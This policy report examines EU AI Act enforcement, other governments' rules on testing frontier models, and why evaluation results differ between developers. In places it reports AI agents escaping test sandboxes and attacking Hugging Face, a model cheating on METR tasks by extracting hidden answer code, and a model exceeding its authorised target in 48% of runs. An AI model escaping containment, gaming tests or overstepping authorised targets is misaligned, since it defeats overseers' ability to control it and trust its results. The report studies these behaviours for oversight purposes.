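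### What EU law requires of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the market, to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling and using the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and secure the model and its hardware. There are no agreed standard protocols yet for most dangerous capabilities, so developers have to show that their own methods are good enough.

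The Code of Practice gives developers a way to comply with Article 55. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, expands the article's few sentences into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

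Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for evaluations. *Internal validity* means that a result is sound for the conditions tested, which requires, for example, running the test enough times and keeping the questions out of the training data. *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. If a model failed to attack a simulated company network in ten attempts, that would be too few for strong internal validity. Even a thousand failed attempts would lack external validity if real networks had weaknesses that the simulated one didn't. *Reproducibility* means that someone with the same data, code and settings would get consistent results.

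The appendix also requires elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage. It gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations and calls for evaluators to get the model version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

Developers that sign the Code must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few dozen organisations in the world are suitable, so developers could use the second exception often and in good faith. If the AI Office adopts strict scores for evaluators' skill and independence, fewer organisations will qualify and this exception will apply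 more often.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has called the use of outside experts an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This simplifies the law a little, because Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, and the detailed requirement for outsiders comes from the Code. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests were adequate, and the AI Office would have to explain why they weren't.

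Under the Code, developers send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally before release, but they don't have to wait for approval. If the office doubts the report, it has to follow up with questions.

### The first requests for information

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It usually starts with a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can talk to the developer informally first. The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

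The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. The date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know it because his firm represents providers. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

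The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The answers about access would be particularly useful in helping the AI Office judge how much weight to give evaluators' reassuring results.

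The consequences for a developer that ignores a request are less clear. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request, and that ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Yet ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine, without mentioning a second request. The Commission may be choosing to start gently, as Mätzler notes that it titled the August letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI systems, as opposed to models, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can still bring a fine.

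After AI agents escaped from test environments over the summer, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the office asked the companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission contacted them in October. The two dates may both be right, because KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, mentions two requests to each company. It says the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

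Virkkunen also told the journalists that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This seriously limits what the Commission can learn by requesting information. A developer relying on records as incomplete as those in the Hugging Face investigation could answer every question honestly and still be wrong. To find out more, the Commission would have to examine the model or the developer's systems itself.

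### When the Commission tests a model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. That condition does not apply when it evaluates a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal warning from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

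As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and Mätzler mentions a new lead scientific adviser who will support testing.

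*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, sets the rules for such an evaluation. The Commission can require access to a model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and its internal state during use, which evaluators may inspect and modify. This access can extend to everything the developer's employees have access to, which is much more access than OpenAI offered in its embedded pilots.

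The access the Commission demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so it would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check whether a filter blocks known jailbreaks.

The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including how fast the model must run. A slow connection can ruin an evaluation. Forty attempts at the UK institute's simulated attack could use four billion tokens, which would take about 46 days at 1,000 tokens a second but less than two and a half days at 20,000.

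The regulation lets the Commission have the developer switch off logging where necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. This would protect secret test questions, but it would also make it harder for the developer to notice that somebody has stolen an evaluator's password. A sensible compromise would be to log who connected and when, but not the questions and answers.

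### Choosing the experts

The Commission can choose independent experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A standing list would save a lot of time, because a new selection procedure could take longer than the few weeks between the end of a model's training and its release.

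When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on repeat appointments might want to please the Commission.

The 12-month look-back is stricter than AEF-1, whose checklist covers only current employment, but much shorter than the 48 months used by the journal PNAS. The regulation also covers contracts with other developers, which addresses the risk that an expert might favour a competitor.

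The Commission is to take these factors into account, but none of them automatically excludes an expert. A strict ban on experts with recent contracts would be hard to apply. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in 2026, so a ban would exclude several of the groups that know these models best.

Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This high bar should stop developers from delaying an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. It also means that an expert may stay despite some doubt about their independence, although the Commission can remove an expert if their circumstances change enough to raise serious doubt.

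### From a finding to a fine

An evaluation has its clearest legal effect when the European Commission wants a developer to reduce a systemic risk. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. An alarming report by an outside group would not meet that condition, though it might persuade the Commission to run its own evaluation. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the clause granting this power does not mention an evaluation.

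The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A developer can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation. One that expected a terrible result might still refuse and pay the fine if the alternative was losing the European market, which could cost it far more than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

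In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order *interim measures* before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the law. To rely on an alarming test result, the Commission therefore has to connect it to a breach, such as a failure to reduce a known risk.

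Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the evidence, though normally only its outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted documents.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Developers replace their models every few months, so a dispute could easily continue after the model has been replaced. Evaluators who expect to defend their results in such a case should keep the full logs and the harness, and ask the Commission to make the developer preserve the exact model version they tested.

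The first case may not involve a test by the Commission. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The regulation does not require an evaluation before proceedings open. If the Commission proceeds on the basis of the companies' replies, the case will concern how well they assessed the risks of their own tests.

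### Does the law cover tests before release?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The escapes happened during internal testing, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question.

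The companies could argue that the exemption plainly applies, because the Act does not cover a model that its developer is testing and has not put on sale, however badly the test goes. The argument against them is that Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks of *developing* a model as well as those of selling it, and this duty would mean very little if it began only after development ended. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a sandbox test becomes a real-world one when an agent escapes by accident.

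The Commission's argument seems stronger, at least for companies that already sell models with systemic risk in the EU. But a court could well give more weight to the explicit exemption. The AI Office would then have little say over how developers test unreleased models for hacking ability, even though this testing is some of their most hazardous work.

The AI Office also needs enough people to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also faces political pressure from President Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Formal cases against two of them would probably increase the tension.

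### Government testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has no such powers. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't make them delay a release. Yet it published detailed, unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 while the Commission was still asking questions. Voluntary agreements are also quick to make, and developers get expert testing in return for access.

The main problem is that a developer can limit its cooperation when a test becomes inconvenient. The institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer has the most reason to cut testing short when it is racing to release a model before a competitor, which may also be when its own checks are most hurried.

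The United States also relies on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and compared them with American ones.

That evaluation shows that testing can also inform governments and businesses about a foreign competitor's products. The findings may be accurate, but an agency that also promotes its own country's industry has a reason to publish unfavourable results about foreign models first. Other governments should check whether the agency applies the same tests to American models and publishes those results as readily.

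### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

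Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making audits mandatory from 2028. An audit may still reveal little about what a model can do, because auditors often check whether a company has followed its own procedures. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer ran a virology test it had promised to run, without assessing whether the test was any good. The value of a mandatory audit therefore depends heavily on whether auditors are allowed to repeat the developer's tests or add their own.

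In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model could then have used the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. The original 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let people report misconduct by auditors. Neither version would have required developers to have a model evaluated, although the bills are often mentioned alongside mandatory audits.

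SB 813 gives developers a reason to seek outside scrutiny without requiring it. However, private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, as evaluators might when developers choose and pay them. Leniency would be more harmful if the certificate also protects the developer in court, because a weak evaluation could then cause someone harmed by the model to lose their case. AB 1405 could somewhat reduce the risk of lenient certification by making bad auditors easier to identify and report.

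### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its advantage is that it covers six of the most important American companies without the need to wait for a law. Their commitments include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not require a company to do anything in response to a test result.

Voluntary commitments can still become stronger over time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that they gradually turn into shared assessments and common standards, and then into market expectations that work much like regulation. For instance, an insurer or a large customer might start asking to see the external auditor's report before signing a contract. This is plausible for faults whose costs fall on customers, but much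 less likely for biological misuse, because most victims of an attack would be people who never bought the product.

### Governments without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and recorded their rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas.

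Few of these provisions have much force. Only 22% are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on what they find. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions cover uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody misuses a system before they can act.

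The percentages need careful interpretation, because counting provisions gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a broad duty to evaluate. The study is also a working paper, and its data set is still changing. Its finding of no binding evaluation duty outside the EU is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers divided laws into provisions.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these states should focus on how people use AI models. He considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and he doubts that smaller powers can constrain companies based in the United States. His case is good where the harm depends on how a model is used. For example, a country can regulate a hospital that relies on a chatbot without the developer's cooperation.

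The approach works less well for dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them, though they may not be visible in any single product. A national regulator could approve a customer service chatbot without discovering that the underlying model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

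Countries without such rules might benefit from the EU's. One argument for this is that the Code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and changing a model for each market would be expensive. One argument against it is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, at little extra cost. Each argument could be right about different measures. If the Code led a developer to train a model not to help with weapons, people elsewhere would probably benefit too, but a developer could easily limit an evaluation report or a filter to Europe.

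Smaller countries could also share one evaluation team, with each government still deciding for itself what to do with the results. A dozen governments that each fund a small evaluation institute will struggle to hire virologists, cyber specialists and machine-learning engineers.

### Approval before release

The arrangements so far generally let a developer release a model without permission. *Safe before sale*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, proposed "approval gates" for foundation models, drawing on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Under the proposal, developers would bear the burden of proof, and the regulator would have wide access to information during development and continue its oversight after release.

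The proposal matters most when results are inconclusive. Suppose a regulator examines 100 models and finds good evidence that 30 are acceptable and five are dangerous, but the evidence on the other 65 is unclear. Then 95 models go on sale if release is the default, but only 30 if approval is required. With today's methods the unclear group would probably be large, so the choice of default could matter more than a modest improvement in the tests.

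Critics can object that regulators don't know what evidence to ask for. A drug trial measures what happens to patients similar to those who will take the drug. No test measures a foundation model's risk of causing a rare catastrophe nearly as directly, and most of the experts the institute itself interviewed in 2024 doubted that evaluations could prove a model safe. An approval system might therefore reject almost every model, or approve models based on tests that prove little. It could also favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford long and expensive studies.

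One reply is that requiring evidence can help create the methods for producing it. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, it also required them to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, which then became far more common. Developers would invest more in evaluation if they couldn't sell a model without it.

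The comparison is only partly convincing. In 1962 researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial, so a law could make companies run them. Nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a model isn't concealing an ability, and a law can't guarantee that companies will find a way.

Regulators could start with narrower approvals, requiring a developer to show that its safeguards withstand a specified set of attacks. Evaluators can already test this, and regulators could allow wider access as the evidence improves. A similar rule could apply to models that people can download, since nobody can withdraw the copies.

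Requiring approval before models are sold would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were still in internal testing. To reduce that kind of risk, a regulator would need to approve the conditions in which developers run hazardous experiments, for example by inspecting the sandbox before a hacking test begins. This is closer to licensing a laboratory than approving a drug. It is also easier for inspectors to check whether a sandbox blocks internet access than whether a model is safe.

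## Why do results from different developers not compare?

A regulator may want to compare models from different companies, for example to decide which to examine first. Published scores are a poor basis for this, even when they come from the same test. Each developer chooses its own harness, settings, scoring rules and model version, and any of these choices can affect a score as much as a real difference in ability.

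### The harness

The harness alone can change a score by tens of percentage points. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability, not dangerous capabilities.

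With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's features also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it became too long. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when the foundation set reasoning effort to "none".

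OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

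The foundation prefers a common, minimal harness for comparing companies' models, while OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI's approach suits tests for dangerous capabilities better, since attackers can also tune a model's settings. However, it allows a fair comparison only if evaluators put the same effort into finding the best settings for every model. A company benefits from a high score on a puzzle benchmark, but a low score on a bioweapons test might let it release a model sooner, so it has less reason to look for settings that would raise that score.

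Small details can matter too. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model may fail dramatically if prompts are formatted differently from those used in its training.

Readers can easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's score of 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement was about 55 percentage points, not 92.

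### The scoring rule

Two evaluators can also get different results from identical runs. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical rule that requires extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours.

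| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

For the same model behavior, a developer that used METR's usual rule would not need the safeguards, but one that left out the cheating would. Even the usual rule gives no clear answer, because its confidence interval reaches 40 hours. The choice of rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates could put it well ahead of Opus 4.6.

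None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. That seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so the independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's own results.

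METR also believes the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so a developer could get a different horizon even if it copied METR's scoring rule exactly.

### Faulty tests

Some tests mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct. OpenAI found many such faults in 2026 when it audited two widely used coding tests. Neither test measures danger directly, but OpenAI uses progress in coding as evidence under its safety framework, so the faults could affect safety decisions.

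SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model tries to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Many of the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

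If faults like these affected every model equally, they would lower all scores but might not change the ranking. Contamination, where models have seen test material in training, is more likely to affect models unequally because developers use different training data. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best reported score had risen in the previous six months.

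OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that an incomplete fix can pass.

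The best models had reached 80.3% on this set, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. We can't tell from the score alone whether it passed them because its work was good, the tests were weak or it had memorized solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

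Both audits may have missed faults. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy. Reviewers in the audit of SWE-bench Pro looked closely only at the tasks the filter had flagged.

### When several institutes test the same model

The best way to find out how much results depend on the evaluator is to have several evaluators test the same model. Government institutes have done this in three joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results.

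On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute initially measured 89.9%, the British one 94.8% and the American one 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's output and to the software that picked out its final answers. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, so most of the original gap had nothing to do with the model's ability at mathematics. A regulator comparing two companies' reports usually couldn't discover this, because it would have the scores but not the code and transcripts.

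The exercise also measured the effect of elicitation. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the three institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute spent extra time refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore's institute used basic instructions with four worked examples and got 77.5. The British institute used basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake, but if three developers had reported these scores for three different models, readers would probably have thought that one model was clearly better.

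Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which examined whether results depend on the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

For the third exercise, institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one of which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. People and two other language models judged whether the two models being tested had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one of these judge models disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than people. For instance, agents sometimes started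 a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. People counted this as a failure, but some judge models counted it as a pass. Two developers with different judge models could therefore report different safety rates for identical behaviour.

People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Developers have to settle such cases before they can calculate a safety rate, and two developers may reasonably settle them differently.

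The other part of the exercise covered hacking. Institutes ran two open models on two sets of tasks, Cybench and Intercode, and varied the settings. To their surprise, most changes made little difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could read and write produced almost no extra successes, and models usually worked around a missing tool.

The choice of test mattered most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. A developer could truthfully report either figure as its model's hacking score. The rule for combining attempts would also have mattered, because each model solved about half of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others. An evaluator who required only one success would give full credit for all of these tasks.

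The small effect of settings in this exercise is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 result. A player of those games has to remember what it has learned over many moves, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning especially hurts performance. The institutes, by contrast, tested two models with a few variations, and both models failed most of the Cybench tasks whatever the settings. The effect of a setting evidently depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator has to measure it in each case.

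### Developers testing each other's models

Developers can also remove some of these differences by running their own tests on a competitor's model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers, so which company's models did better depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure.

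Using one company's test on both companies' models makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't equalize the effort put into getting the best performance from each model. Each company knows its own models better and can probably get better results from them. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it was not aiming for an exact comparison.

### Versions and safeguards

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a developer tested. With the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. A company may also sell several sizes of a model under one family name, and a good safety result for one size is not good evidence about another. In the third joint exercise, South Korea's institute found that larger models usually behaved more safely than smaller ones, but one large model did worse on fraud than the smaller model in its family.

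A model may also change during development, so evaluators may test different checkpoints under the same name, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Safeguards can reverse how two models rank on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose one model can answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions, but its filter blocks nine in ten of them. It will score about 6%. A model that can answer only 20% but has no filter will score 20%. The second product is easier to misuse, as its higher score indicates, but the first model would be more dangerous if somebody got past the filter or stole the model.

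OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows why developers should state the safeguards for every model they compare. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This compares the models fairly only if Astra also ran without production safeguards. In the UK institute's test, with the cyber classifiers off for both models, Astra did worse than Sol.

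### Different thresholds

Developers might respond differently to models with the same abilities and scores because they define dangerous capability differently. METR collected the definitions in December 2025. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model's help to people with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. A trial that found a large gain for novices might put a model over OpenAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind would also need to estimate how much harm those novices would do.

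Companies also use the same words for different levels. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to make a known weapon, and "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Such a person might fit either of Microsoft's descriptions, so a model that OpenAI rates "High" could be "High" or "Critical" at Microsoft.

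A result can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose 4% of novices could complete a dangerous task without AI, 10% could with existing models and 12% could with a new one. The new model triples the success rate without AI, but raises the rate with existing models by only a fifth. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If four releases in a row each raised the success rate by a fifth, it would more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), though no company would have reported a large increase.

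Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies can't solve this measurement problem just by copying each other, because a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk.

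The percentages depend on judgement, and another team might have chosen or weighted the criteria differently. The researchers rated written commitments, not what companies do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. The finding about discretionary wording is easier to verify, because anyone can read the frameworks. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. This flexibility can be practical while the science is uncertain, but it limits what outsiders can verify, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause has met its commitment whether or not it pauses.

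Vague wording could also weaken California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Skipping a virology test clearly violates a framework that promises that test before every release, but would almost never clearly violate one that promises to test "as appropriate." The law may therefore give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, which would make their results even harder to compare.

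## How much of the methodology can be standardised?

The AI Act's call for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" is hard to satisfy in full. A protocol becomes a standard when many people have used it, largely unchanged, for long enough to trust it, but the best way to test a foundation model can change within months. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) observed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed for the quality of these evaluations, and developers still have no agreed protocol for most dangerous capabilities.

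Evaluators could standardise five things: the test items (the questions and tasks), the procedure for running them, the grading, the report, and the level of evidence that a conclusion requires. They can standardise some of these without the others. For example, two companies could fill in the same report form for different tests, or run identical tests and disagree about how many failed attempts are reassuring.

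### Test items

Models would be easiest to compare if every developer tested them on the same items. With a shared set of 300 virology questions, for example, no company could blame a worrying score on harder questions, and regulators could track progress from one generation of models to the next.

Standardising the test questions limits coverage, because a shared list includes only the dangers its writers thought of. Developers who know the list can also prepare their models for it, and a good result would then be a poor guide to how a model handles any other question. Exam boards deal with a similar problem by writing new questions each year to a fixed specification, which sets how many questions each topic gets and how hard they should be. Evaluators could standardise a specification for dangerous-capability tests in the same way and keep replacing the questions.

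### Prompts and grading

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that grading should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may need to differ. A common protocol would have to respect this distinction.

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of two models is better at troubleshooting failed virus cultures. Model A does well with questions in plain text. Model B learned from requests divided into labelled sections, and with plain text it often misses part of the question. The scores might look like this:

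| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models get plain text | 62% | 41% |
| Each model gets its best format | 64% | 73% |

If the regulator tested the models with identical prompts, it would worry about the wrong one. An attacker using model B would soon discover the better format, so the second row is the relevant one.

By contrast, the regulator needs to grade both models with the same rubric and the same grader. If the grader gave model A credit for naming the cause of a failure but also required a remedy from model B, neither row would be a fair comparison. The software that picks out a model's final answer from the surrounding text is harder to classify. Differences in that software accounted for part of the gap between government institutes' scores in their first joint exercise. It seems reasonable to fix the criteria for a correct answer but adjust the extraction software until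 it finds both models' answers reliably.

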